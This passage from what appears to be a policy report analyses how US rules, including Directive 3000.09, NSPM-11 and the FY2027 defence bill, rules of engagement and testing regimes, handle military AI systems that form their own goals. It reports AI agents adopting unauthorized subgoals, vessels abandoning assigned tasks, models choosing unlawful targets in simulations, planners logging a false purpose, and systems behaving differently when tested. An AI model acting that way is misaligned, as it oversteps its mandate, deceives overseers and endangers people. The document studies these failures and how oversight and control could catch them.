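Goals also matter when a weapon changes. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, "intended mission sets", environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. DoD's AI ethics principles, which apply to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, call for "explicit, well-defined uses". A reviewer could cite that phrase against a machine whose tasks nobody had listed, though its developer could reply that "escort convoys" is an explicit use, however many subgoals it involves.

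The directive excludes mines and unguided munitions. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and systems that are not weapon systems, and these three exclusions matter more for goal formation. The cyber exclusion is awkward because the best-documented cases of AI agents adopting unauthorized subgoals, the break-ins that Anthropic and METR investigated in 2026, happened during hacking exercises. A military agent that did the same on a real cyber mission would not be subject to the directive's senior reviews, though other rules may apply.

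### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm is then allowed to hunt for them one by one.

At launch, the swarm is a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator has selected "a particular formation of enemy tanks", one of the directive's examples of a specific target group. It therefore needs no senior review.

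Which targets the swarm may still attack depends on what the operator selected. If the operator selected those particular vehicles, they remain legitimate targets for a semi-autonomous weapon wherever they have gone, as long as the swarm can recognize them. If the operator selected the formation, that target no longer exists. In practice, it is difficult to tell the original tanks from others of the same model. A tank that drives at 30 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres, and other units may be in that area too. A swarm that attacks any matching tank it finds there is selecting targets by type, so it no longer counts as semi-autonomous.

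On this reading, a weapon can start a mission as semi-autonomous and end it as autonomous with no change to its software. Its goal also changes from destroying a specific formation to destroying the tanks in an area, although a log might record both as the same task. The requirement to respect time and area limits would help if the commander had set tight ones, such as 15 minutes and a two-kilometre box. But if the box was large enough to allow for the tanks moving, the swarm could stay inside it and still attack the wrong unit.

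Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous partly by how people intend it to work, so a swarm's developer could argue that the classification still holds if tanks scatter unexpectedly. That argument would be weak if the designers had programmed the swarm to search for scattered vehicles, because they plainly expected tanks to scatter. Reviewers could also ask how the swarm would recognize the right ones.

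### Planning software that nominates targets

In the second case, a planning agent combines radar and drone video, decides which boats threaten the convoy and recommends them as targets to the watch officer. The officer approves one, and a missile homes in on it.

Under the directive, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may cue potential targets to an operator by itself. The planning agent's status is uncertain because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from DoD's general dictionary and does not specify whether separate planning software belongs to the weapon it serves. If the software is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not apply to it.

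The missile must still allow appropriate human judgment, but that requirement may have little effect if the agent has done most of the target selection. If the agent nominates 40 boats and the officer has one minute to review them, each boat gets a second and a half. The officer has still formally selected every target. Requiring a minimum amount of time or independent information would give the officer more chance to judge them, but the standard specifies neither because DoD wanted it to fit every setting.

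If the officer switches on automatic approval, the agent and the missile together select and attack boats without an operator, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Neither does so alone, since the agent fires nothing and the missile only follows instructions. A sensible reviewer would treat them as one system, but that should not depend on the reviewer, because the agent and the missile may come from different companies under different contracts.

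None of this regulates the agent's choice of objective, such as the punctuality that the convoy agent added to its commander's aims. Directive 3000.09 requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not require those interfaces to show the goals behind a recommendation.

### An unarmed vehicle that gives itself a new task

The directive does not cover the Naval Research Laboratory's underwater survey vehicle because it is unarmed and not a weapon system. That seems reasonable for a machine that maps the seabed, since having three senior Pentagon officials review every research vehicle would waste their time.

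The exclusion is harder to justify when an unarmed machine works with armed ones. Suppose the vehicle abandons its survey to follow an unidentified submarine and sends the submarine's position to a warship. The submarine's crew notices it is being followed and turns towards the convoy, and the warship's captain has to decide whether to fire. The directive covers the warship's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the vehicle's decision to follow the submarine, which led to the confrontation and was the only decision a machine made alone.

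Fitting a weapon would bring the vehicle under the directive, but might not lead anyone to examine how it chooses its tasks. If an operator selected every target, the vehicle would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if it kept the software that made it leave its survey. Reviewers would still have to check the weapon's legality and test the whole system. They could notice the goal-forming software while doing so, but no rule directs them to examine it.

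### A mission outside the approved set

In the last case, an armed vessel has passed both reviews, and officials have approved it to defend convoys in a strait by selecting and attacking hostile drone boats. During a mission, it infers that the boats come from a launch site on the coast and adopts a new goal, "the launch site is out of action".

This looks like a change of mission set, which should require new approval. But the directive requires that approval for modified versions of a weapon, and nobody has modified this one. The same software that officials approved produced the new mission. The mission also arose in minutes, and senior officials who review a weapon before formal development or fielding cannot respond that quickly.

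Other provisions would prohibit the attack itself. Combatant commanders must use a weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing and approval. Destroying a site that no commander intended to target would also be an unintended engagement. On paper, these rules protect the launch site reasonably well, but they are less useful if the vessel leaves the convoy to watch the site or waits outside the harbour for boats to emerge. It could then pursue a campaign that nobody had ordered while attacking only approved targets inside the approved area.

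Reviewers could prevent much of this by approving a precise set of missions and requiring designers to build in a hard constraint that stops the vessel from committing to any goal outside that set. But program offices have an incentive to define missions broadly, which makes the constraint rule out fewer goals. An office that describes the mission as "defend convoys" may need another review when the navy wants to protect a port, whereas "maritime security" would cover both.

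Replacing the software could trigger a new review, because substantially different algorithms count as a modification. The directive does not define "substantial", and Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models will make that question harder to avoid. A force that swapped the model inside an approved weapon would have good reason to treat the change as substantial, given the differences Jensen and colleagues found between models. If the model were in separate planning software, the force might not have to decide whether the change was substantial.

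### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave DoD 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. DoD had not published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public version of the rules.

The memorandum requires AI systems for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This addresses goals more directly than anything in the directive, because it covers the outcomes a machine pursues as well as the targets it attacks. The standard is demanding if "internal behavior" means more than outward obedience, because a reward-seeking model can behave well in tests without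 being steerable in this sense.

Steerability concerns the objectives people have given a machine. It doesn't specify who may give them, which subgoals the machine may add, or when the machine must ask before changing tasks. A patrol vessel ordered to keep a convoy safe may still be steerable if it leaves its station to identify unknown boats, since it is pursuing that objective. Controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is more useful here. It could cover a bad choice of task as easily as a bad choice of target, provided somebody is in contact with the machine and notices the mistake.

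Horowitz, who had helped write the previous administration's AI policies, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. He told Breaking Defense that DoD had already announced the directive's update. According to the same article, the safeguards' practical effect would depend heavily on the revised text.

The memorandum followed a public dispute in February between DoD and Anthropic over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 does not name the company, but it requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system the forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Even this dispute used the usual line of target selection. A ban on Claude in fully autonomous weapons would not, by itself, stop a force from using Claude to set objectives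 for semi-autonomous ones.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put parts of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require DoD to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment. According to Liang, the draft would also require systems to be designed and used so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had introduced a separate bill on human judgment in autonomous weapons, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 4 June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that he also added a provision to the committee's draft.

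The draft would also set testing requirements, create a central repository for incident reports and list prohibited uses, according to the committee's summary quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons or applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and linked the measure to the dispute with Anthropic.

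A statute would be harder to change than a directive, and an incident repository might provide evidence about how machines form goals, which nobody outside DoD has now. But if only unintended attacks count as incidents, the repository would omit a vessel that abandons its convoy and harms no one. Responsibility also differs from judgment, because a commander can be responsible for a machine's choice of task without having known about it.

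A provision in the House version would reach further into planning. It would require DoD to set guidelines for AI that helps to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision mentions operational planning and target development as well as recommendations to attack. It would clearly cover the agent that nominates boats to the watch officer, whether or not that agent belongs to a weapon system. Guidelines are weaker than a senior review, but these would apply to planning, where a machine is most likely to add an objective of its own.

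The Senate bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin considering it received 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed to end debate (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's. That month, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

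The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The text has a section on operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, such as the convoy escort. The June proposals on human judgment and planning software will have legal force only if they are in the act the president signs.

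### A wider definition or a tighter one

While DoD was revising the directive, two groups of outside experts disagreed about how much to change. CSIS wants to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is "the software that commands one and directs the force". It argues that officials still picture a drone or missile when they apply the definition, although the decision to strike may come from software running elsewhere.

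This would settle the case of the agent and the missile with automatic approval, because the agent would itself be an autonomous weapon system and nobody could avoid review by buying the two parts separately. CSIS also argues that NSPM-11 supports its reading, partly because the memorandum places accountability at every level of command. That part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the accountability passage deals with censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention the use of force.

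Just Security argues that the existing definitions need clarifying but not replacing. It recommends that DoD use examples such as scattered tanks to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, and that DoD state how it classifies AI agents that draft courses of action. It also emphasizes that a weapon's classification depends on what a force allows it to do, as with Anduril's Altius drone.

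The two proposals differ mainly over whether capability or permitted use should determine if a system counts as autonomous. Under the CSIS wording, software "capable of" attacking alone would count even if its users always kept a person in charge. That could require senior review for many systems that never attack alone. Classifying by use avoids this, but a force under pressure can change a setting much faster than it can complete a review. The directive already forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. In wartime, a technical lock that kept the autonomous mode off until that approval arrived would be more reliable than the prohibition alone.

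Neither proposal would do much to regulate how machines set goals. The definition that CSIS recommends excludes an agent that chooses the objectives, sends the drones and drafts the options but leaves an officer to select the targets. CSIS also suggests at one point that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the planning agent, but arguably also a logistics program that decides which unit gets ammunition first.

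A narrower option would be to review any software that can change an armed machine's task without a person's approval. This would cover the patrol vessel and the agent directing the convoy's escort, but not the warehouse. The main difficulty would be defining a task. If the approved task is "protect the convoy", the vessel can investigate, warn, block or pursue without changing it. But if the task is "hold station on the coastal side", the vessel needs permission even to move out of a tanker's way.

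## Rules of engagement for machines that choose their tasks

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority about when, where, how and against whom a force may fight. Commanders tailor them to each operation, so they can specify what a patrol vessel may do near four unidentified boats in far more detail than DoD Directive 3000.09 does. The Department of Defense makes the people who authorize, direct or operate an autonomous weapon responsible for following ROE. If the vessel picks its own task, those people have to make sure that rules written for one task still work for another.

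### What the rules contain and who issues them

Most rules of engagement for real operations are secret. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a manual for US military lawyers, reprints the public parts of the US standing rules, which date from 2005. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains sample rules that any country can adapt, and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a similar guide.

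Many of the Sanremo rules have blanks to fill in. One bans approaching within a specified distance of specified forces. Others cover warning shots, boarding, shadowing, and aiming weapons in someone's direction. Rules of engagement therefore regulate much more than firing, but Cole and colleagues write that these rules "are not used to assign missions or tasks"; operation orders do that.

In the United States, the secretary of defense approves the standing rules and can add rules for a particular operation. Some weapons and tactics need permission from the president, the secretary or a combatant commander, who typically runs operations across a whole region. Lower-level commanders can add restrictions but must notify the secretary if they tighten rules the secretary approved.

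The two handbooks set opposite defaults for actions that the rules don't address. Under the US rules, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for higher approval. Under the Sanremo approach, a commander may take an unaddressed action only in self-defence. Officers apply either default with common sense, but software would apply it literally. Under the Sanremo default, the patrol vessel might not call a warship for help because its rules didn't cover radio calls. Under the US default, it might use its siren and searchlight on a fishing fleet all night because no rule restricted them.

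ROE also change during an operation. In the Sanremo procedure, a commander requests a new rule and explains the need for it, and a higher headquarters approves or refuses. Each message lists every rule in force, so units need only the latest one. In the handbook's sample exchange, a commander enforcing UN sanctions asks to enter a country's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. Headquarters refuses because of ongoing diplomacy, which a ship's sensors could not have detected.

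The sample reply also contains an error, because its opening paragraph authorizes rule 20C but the list below authorizes 20D. An officer would query this, and software that reads ROE messages would need to do the same. A vessel that has lost contact may act on a permission that headquarters has since withdrawn. To limit this risk, designers could make permissions expire after a set time while prohibitions stay in force.

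### Self-defence, hostile acts and hostile intent

Under the US standing rules, unit commanders have a right and an obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or other designated people or property. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and the judgment depends on all the facts known at the time.

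The force must also be necessary and proportional. Necessity lasts as long as the hostile act or intent does. The response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires. If time allows, forces should first warn the other side and let it withdraw. Cole and colleagues allow force only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough.

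The US definition of a hostile act includes force that directly impedes the mission of US forces, which is risky when a machine forms its own goals. Suppose the patrol vessel decides to inspect a fishing boat and the crew shoves it away with poles. If the software treats the inspection as its mission, the shove counts as a hostile act. To prevent this, "mission" has to mean what the commander ordered, not whatever subgoal the vessel is pursuing.

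It is also unclear how far self-defence should protect a vessel with nobody aboard. The US definition covers attacks on "U.S. forces", which arguably include uncrewed vessels. The Sanremo menu has separate rules on protecting a force's property, with options that range from prohibiting force to permitting deadly force. A commander who treated the vessel as property could prohibit it from endangering a life, even to prevent ramming or capture. This is one of the few ways a machine can be more restrained than a crewed ship.

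The merchant ships are a harder case because, under the US rules, only the president or the secretary of defense may authorize the defence of foreign nationals and their property. The vessel's authority to protect a tanker could therefore depend on the tanker's flag, even though "protect the convoy" covers every ship.

### What a goal does to a limit

Most rules of engagement permit, restrict or prohibit actions, although the duty of self-defence can require them. Permission to fire warning shots, for example, is not in itself a reason to fire them. But a machine with a goal has a reason to take any available action that brings the goal closer, and each permission makes more actions available.

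Suppose a rule bans the patrol vessel from going within 500 metres of an unidentified boat, and the vessel's camera works better at closer range. An officer might stop at 800 metres, where the view is good enough. Software that maximizes the chance of identification would go to 500 metres, since each metre helps a little. If its range estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 metres, it would be closer than 500 metres half the time. To keep that to 5%, it would have to aim for about 533 metres. That margin would satisfy the rule, but a fishing crew would probably find 533 metres just as alarming as 500.

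Actions that are permitted individually can also be excessive in combination. The rules may allow the vessel to shadow a boat, illuminate it and broadcast warnings, but if it does all three for an hour, the crew could reasonably call it harassment, which the Sanremo menu covers separately. The US rules address this by directing commanders to consider the mission and the higher commander's intent as well as the ROE. Software that treats the ROE as its only constraints omits that step. Designers could add a penalty for each use of a permission, so that the vessel stops once it has collected enough information, but they would again have to express a commander's restraint as a number.

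### From the ethical governor to checklists

The best-known attempt to put such rules into software is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2007 in work funded by the US Army. It sits between the software that chooses an action and the weapon that carries it out, and it can veto an attack. Arkin divided the rules into prohibitions, mostly from the law of war, and obligations, mostly from the ROE. The governor allows lethal force only if the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for the combination of weapon, aim and firing position that is likely to destroy the target with the least damage to anything else. It allows more of this damage for targets of greater military importance.

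In a simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the software governor blocked the attack because the site was protected. This showed that software can apply such a rule once the people and the place have been identified, but not that an aircraft could tell fighters from mourners.

Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed a stricter use of logic in 2006. Their robots would act only if software could prove from a formal code that the action was permissible. The proof would make the decision easy to audit, but even a valid proof would not justify an attack if it assumed that mourners were fighters.

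Some steps of the targeting checklist in the Sanremo handbook are harder to encode than others. Software could look up whether the ROE authorize an attack, whether the target is on a no-strike list and whether the orders permit collateral damage. Other steps require judging whether destroying the target offers a definite military advantage and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A program could follow the steps in order and still approve an unlawful attack because it got one answer wrong.

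Neither Arkin's governor nor the checklist examines how the machine came to be where it is. The governor checks only lethal actions, so an autonomous vessel moving towards a fishing boat would not trigger it.

### Whether language models follow the rules

A language model can read ROE as written, so nobody has to translate them into logic. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps handout on ROE and the military's ethics regulation. Language models drafted the questions, and people checked the answers. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models were better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality.

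These scores are weak evidence of how a model would behave in command of a vessel. Each question has three options, and the correct answer comes from the source text. One is about how much force self-defence allows, and the correct option is almost word for word the US rule on proportionality. A model can recognize that sentence without being able to judge how much force would stop four boats. Some questions aren't about combat at all, including one about an officer's financial disclosure. Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a sign that a model is ready for autonomous use.

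*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) had models recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. It tested whether they complied with the law of war, which rules of engagement must respect but often supplement with stricter limits. Claude Opus 4.6 complied at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied, the best result of nine models. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31%, and compressing it to 4-bit precision to save memory cut that to 7.5%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, accounting for 38% of all violations.

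Models that identified more of the constraints also complied more often, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to identify a constraint. This supports showing the model the relevant rule when it makes a decision. The study is weakened by using three of the nine tested models to judge the answers, although they followed scoring rules written by military lawyers.

Even 92% would be low for a vessel that makes many such decisions. If each one carried an independent 8% risk of a violation, the chance of getting through 20 without one would be about 19%. Real patrols would mostly involve easier cases than these scenarios, so the actual chance should be higher. But a jammed vessel could not consult a large model ashore and might have to rely on a small one aboard. The small models did worst, and they took 27 to 31 seconds per decision at full precision.

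A model that does well on a test of the rules may still break them while pursuing a goal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 90 multi-turn crisis simulations. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. GPT-4o chose unlawful targets even though it shared the top score on the multiple-choice test. The two studies measured different things, so the gap between test score and behaviour cannot be measured exactly. Test conditions may matter too, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

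Johns and colleagues recommend a separate compliance checker that reviews a model's output and refers doubtful cases to a person. The checker is similar to Arkin's governor, but uses a language model for the part that formal logic handled badly. It should catch some mistakes, but if the checker is a copy of the model it reviews, both may overlook the same constraint. A checker that reviews only attacks would also miss a provocative choice of task.

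### Limits that stand in for judgment

Hostile intent, necessity and proportionality are hard to encode because they depend on what other people mean to do and on how much a result matters. Cole and colleagues say that no checklist can determine hostile intent. They list possible signs, such as aiming weapons or closing to within firing range, but what each sign means depends on the circumstances. A fishing boat, for example, may come within range of a warship only to fish.

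One reply is that a commander can make these judgments for the machine beforehand, by limiting force to a certain area, period and class of target. If the vessel may fire only on uncrewed explosive boats, for the next two hours, in water that other ships have left, few people are at risk and there is little left to weigh. DoD Directive 3000.09 relies on similar limits on time and area.

This works well for missile defence and in empty water. It seems less suited to a busy strait, where a limit that protects fishermen may also stop the vessel from engaging most attackers. Specifying a target class also helps only if the vessel can recognize it, and a term like "uncrewed boat" is hard to apply to a radar contact at night.

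Self-chosen goals weaken the argument further, because proportionality in attack compares civilian harm with the expected military advantage, which depends on the goal. Sinking a boat that might return tomorrow has little value if the goal is to get today's convoy through the strait, but much more if the autonomous vessel has adopted the goal of ending all attacks from that coast. The vessel could make an attack look proportionate by giving itself a more ambitious goal. Designers should therefore fix the value of each kind of target based on the commander's order and prevent the software from revising it.

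### A card for the patrol vessel

Soldiers usually carry a short card that summarizes the ROE. An invented card for the convoy escort might have six rules:

1. Stay outside the coastal state's territorial sea.
2. Approach unidentified boats only to identify them, and no closer than 1,000 metres.
3. Warn boats by radio, light or siren. Warning shots need the watch officer's permission.
4. Do not point weapons or fire-control radar at unidentified boats.
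5. Use force only on the watch officer's order, against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.
6. Ask before doing anything else, except ordinary navigation and communication.

| Goal the vessel might choose | Status under the card |
|---|---|
| The boats are identified | Allowed, from 1,000 metres or more |
| A crewed warship is on its way | Allowed as communication |
| The vessel is between the boats and the convoy | Allowed, unless it means approaching the boats |
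| The boats' harbour is under watch | Needs permission, and must be done from outside territorial waters |
| The boats are disabled | Needs the watch officer's order |
| No fishing boat works within five miles of the convoy | Unclear, because rule 3 allows each warning |

The card does not adequately cover the last goal. It allows the vessel to warn any boat, so the vessel could clear the fishing grounds one radio call at a time. Each call would follow the rules, but a commander who wanted good relations with people on the coast would object to the result.

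Even a goal that the card clearly allows can lead to a request to fire. Suppose the four boats are drifting 8 kilometres away, and the vessel approaches at 10 metres per second to identify them. Its software flags that they may carry rockets with a range of 2 kilometres. After ten minutes the vessel is within that range. The boats have not answered its calls, and one crew, alarmed by the approach, starts its engine and turns towards the vessel. The software now counts three signs of hostile intent: the boats are within firing range, they have ignored a warning, and one seems to be on an attack course. It requests the watch officer's permission to fire.

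The vessel has followed the card throughout, and each item in its request is accurate, but the vessel itself closed the distance. A judgment based on all the facts would take this into account, unlike a score that only counts warning signs. The officer needs to know who approached whom, regardless of who is legally liable for any attack that follows.

The software could provide this by splitting the closing speed into two parts, *c* = *v*ₚ + *v*ᵦ, where *v*ₚ is the patrol vessel's speed towards the boats and *v*ᵦ is the boats' speed towards the vessel. Only *v*ᵦ is evidence of what the crews intend, and for most of the approach it was roughly zero, while *v*ₚ was 10 metres per second.

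The vessel could also turn away and check whether the boats follow. Cole and colleagues list changing course and speed among the ways to find out whether a contact is still on an attack course. A seventh rule could require this before any request to fire. Turning away would put no sailors aboard the vessel at risk, but attackers who learned of the rule could use feints to drive the vessel off its station. The rule would therefore need an exception when turning away would expose the merchant ships.

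### Should ROE list goals?

A list of permitted goals in the ROE would have closed the gap over the fishing grounds. One argument against such a list is that a mission's goals belong in the operation order, which the commander can change without asking a higher headquarters. Both handbooks keep tactics out of ROE, and the US handbook warns that including them only limits flexibility. Another argument is that a complete list would defeat the purpose of a machine that can form new goals when something unexpected happens.

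However, ROE already regulate some goals in practice. One Sanremo rule allows forces to approach a contact to within a set distance for a specified purpose, such as establishing its identity. Others permit or prohibit shadowing, harassment and diverting ships. These rules exist because such actions can start a fight before anyone fires. The risk is the same when a machine chooses the action.

The most practical arrangement would leave ordinary goals to the operation order and put only provocative ones in the ROE, such as approaching, following, blocking or driving off people who have not attacked. Each could be permitted, prohibited or retained, which are statuses that ROE already use. A retained goal needs a named commander's approval, given case by case or for a set period, area or mission. The vessel could still set itself a new goal, but it would need permission if that goal involved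 any of these actions.

A weakness of rules based on purpose is that software can log a purpose more easily than anyone can check it. A planner could record "identify the boats" while it blocks their way home, and a language model could write a persuasive justification. So the rule also needs an observable end point. For example, permission to approach could lapse once the camera has a clear image of each boat, or after ten minutes. The vessel would then have to move away, whatever reason it had logged for staying.

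## Testing and verifying a system whose goals can change

Engineers can easily test whether a patrol vessel obeys an order to move away from a fishing boat after ten minutes, by sending it to a boat and timing how long it stays. It is much harder to test whether the vessel was right to approach the boat at all, because that depends on what else was happening in the strait and what the commander wanted. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the need. If the vessel can adopt goals that nobody specified, the specification covers less of what it might do, so engineers have to rely more on validation.

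### What Section 3 of the directive requires

Section 3 of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must use realistic conditions and adaptive adversaries. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour that nobody designed but that arises from the interaction of a system's parts. McKenney and Ruml's simulated ship, which patrolled without being programmed to, is a harmless example.

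The directive's definition of failure affects what testers look for. It broadly defines a failure as any inability to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, jamming, a decoy or a surprise on the battlefield. But it defines minimizing failures more narrowly, as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives. A patrol vessel that leaves its convoy to follow a trawler has failed under the broad definition. If it fires at nobody and the convoy arrives safely, however, a test programme that counts only unintended engagements and completed missions would record a success.

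Testing continues after the first operational trials. Any later change to the system requires new tests to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new operating states. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the AI quickly on new data to correct bad behaviour. However, each correction produces a new version, and the old test results are weaker evidence about it.

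### The state transition matrix

The directive's glossary defines an operating state as a variable or list of variables that reflects the system's status. The state transition matrix shows which states the system can move to from each state. An invented matrix for a very simple patrol vessel might look like this.

| From | To "on station" | To "investigating" | To "warning" | To "firing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
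| On station | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investigating | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Warning | Yes | Yes | – | Only on an officer's order |
| Firing | Yes | No | Yes | – |

A system with *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1) transitions to check, so this vessel, with four states, has 12. Adding "following a boat" as a fifth state makes 20. The Pentagon's operational test office can require extra tests of the new state, and a change to the matrix may require retesting the whole system. Checking every transition works well for a machine with a few modes.

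Goal formation makes the matrix grow very quickly, because the vessel's next action may depend on its pending goals as well as its current one. With five possible goals, one active and each of the others either pending or absent, there are 5 × 2⁴ = 80 states and 6,320 transitions. Ten goals give 5,120 states and about 26 million transitions.

Testers could keep the matrix small by treating "pursuing a goal" as a single state, but then it would never change, however many goals the vessel invented, and so would never trigger a retest. If each goal counts as a state, a language-model planner could add a row to the matrix mid-mission, when nobody can test it. The directive does not specify how finely to divide the states. Its retesting rules are written for changes that people make to a system, so a goal that the vessel forms at sea would probably not trigger them.

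Important changes can also leave the matrix unchanged. In the earlier convoy example, shifting 0.05 of weight from protection to information made the vessel investigate the boats instead of shielding the merchant ships. Both actions were possible before and after the shift, so the matrix stayed the same. The general rule on testing changes would still apply, but a program office that looked only at the matrix would see no reason to retest the whole system.

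### How the cases multiply

A tester who tries every order in which the vessel could pursue its goals soon runs out of time. If the vessel can pursue each of *n* goals at most once, the number of possible sequences is the sum of *n*!/(*n* − *k*)! for every length *k* from 1 to *n*. Each sequence would also have to be tested in every situation, and ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether the link is working and whether fishing boats are nearby, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations.

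| Available goals | Sequences | Sequences in 1,024 situations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 15,360 |
| 5 | 325 | 332,800 |
| 10 | 9,864,100 | About 10.1 billion |

These figures are too low for a real vessel, because it could return to the same goal many times and its surroundings could change between goals.

Simulation helps a great deal. At one second per run, 10.1 billion runs would take one computer about 320 years, but 10,000 computers could finish in 12 days. Testers can also choose a small set of situations that covers many combinations of conditions. Six are enough to cover every combination of any two of the ten conditions, which would expose a fault that appears only when it is dark and the link is down. They would not reliably expose a fault that needs four conditions and a particular order of goals. A simulated fishing crew also does only what its programmers thought a fishing crew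 would do, so even a complete set of runs might omit behaviour that the vessel would handle wrongly at sea.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers can't try everything, so they usually try a sample and estimate how often the system fails. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

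| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicle responded correctly in all six of its runs in Chesapeake Bay. For so few trials the exact formula is more accurate than the approximation, and it gives an upper bound of 39% on how often the vehicle would choose the wrong goal. That bound would apply to real missions only if the six runs had been a random sample of them.

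A vessel that makes 20 significant choices a day makes 600 in a month. Even with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it has about a 45% chance of making at least one bad choice in that time. How much this matters depends on the choice, since a needless radio warning does little harm but a needless confrontation could start a fight.

Counting failures also requires someone to decide what a failure is. That is easy when a missile misses, but officers could reasonably disagree about whether the vessel should have investigated the four boats or shielded the convoy. If two experienced commanders disagree about one choice in ten, testers can't use their verdicts to show that the vessel chooses wrongly less than once in 1,000 choices. Testers can measure clear violations, such as entering forbidden waters, with that precision, but they can't do the same for poor judgment.

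The bound on the failure rate applies only to the version tested, in conditions like those the testers sampled. If engineers replace the language model in a planner, testers must start the count again, or at least give the old trials much less weight. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models, they would need 100 clean trials a day, with no time left to fix any problems they found. Trials are also weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

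An intelligent enemy can make the bound almost irrelevant. Suppose the vessel always chooses badly when boats approach in two groups from opposite sides, and such an approach occurs in one of every 5,000 random trials. A series of 3,000 trials would miss the fault 55% of the time. An enemy who discovered it could send two groups every day and trigger the fault on every mission. Testers can look for such weaknesses by having a search program or a team of officers try to fool the vessel. This is probably the best way to find emergent behaviour, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the searchers choose the hardest cases instead of typical ones.

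### Proofs about an agent's choices

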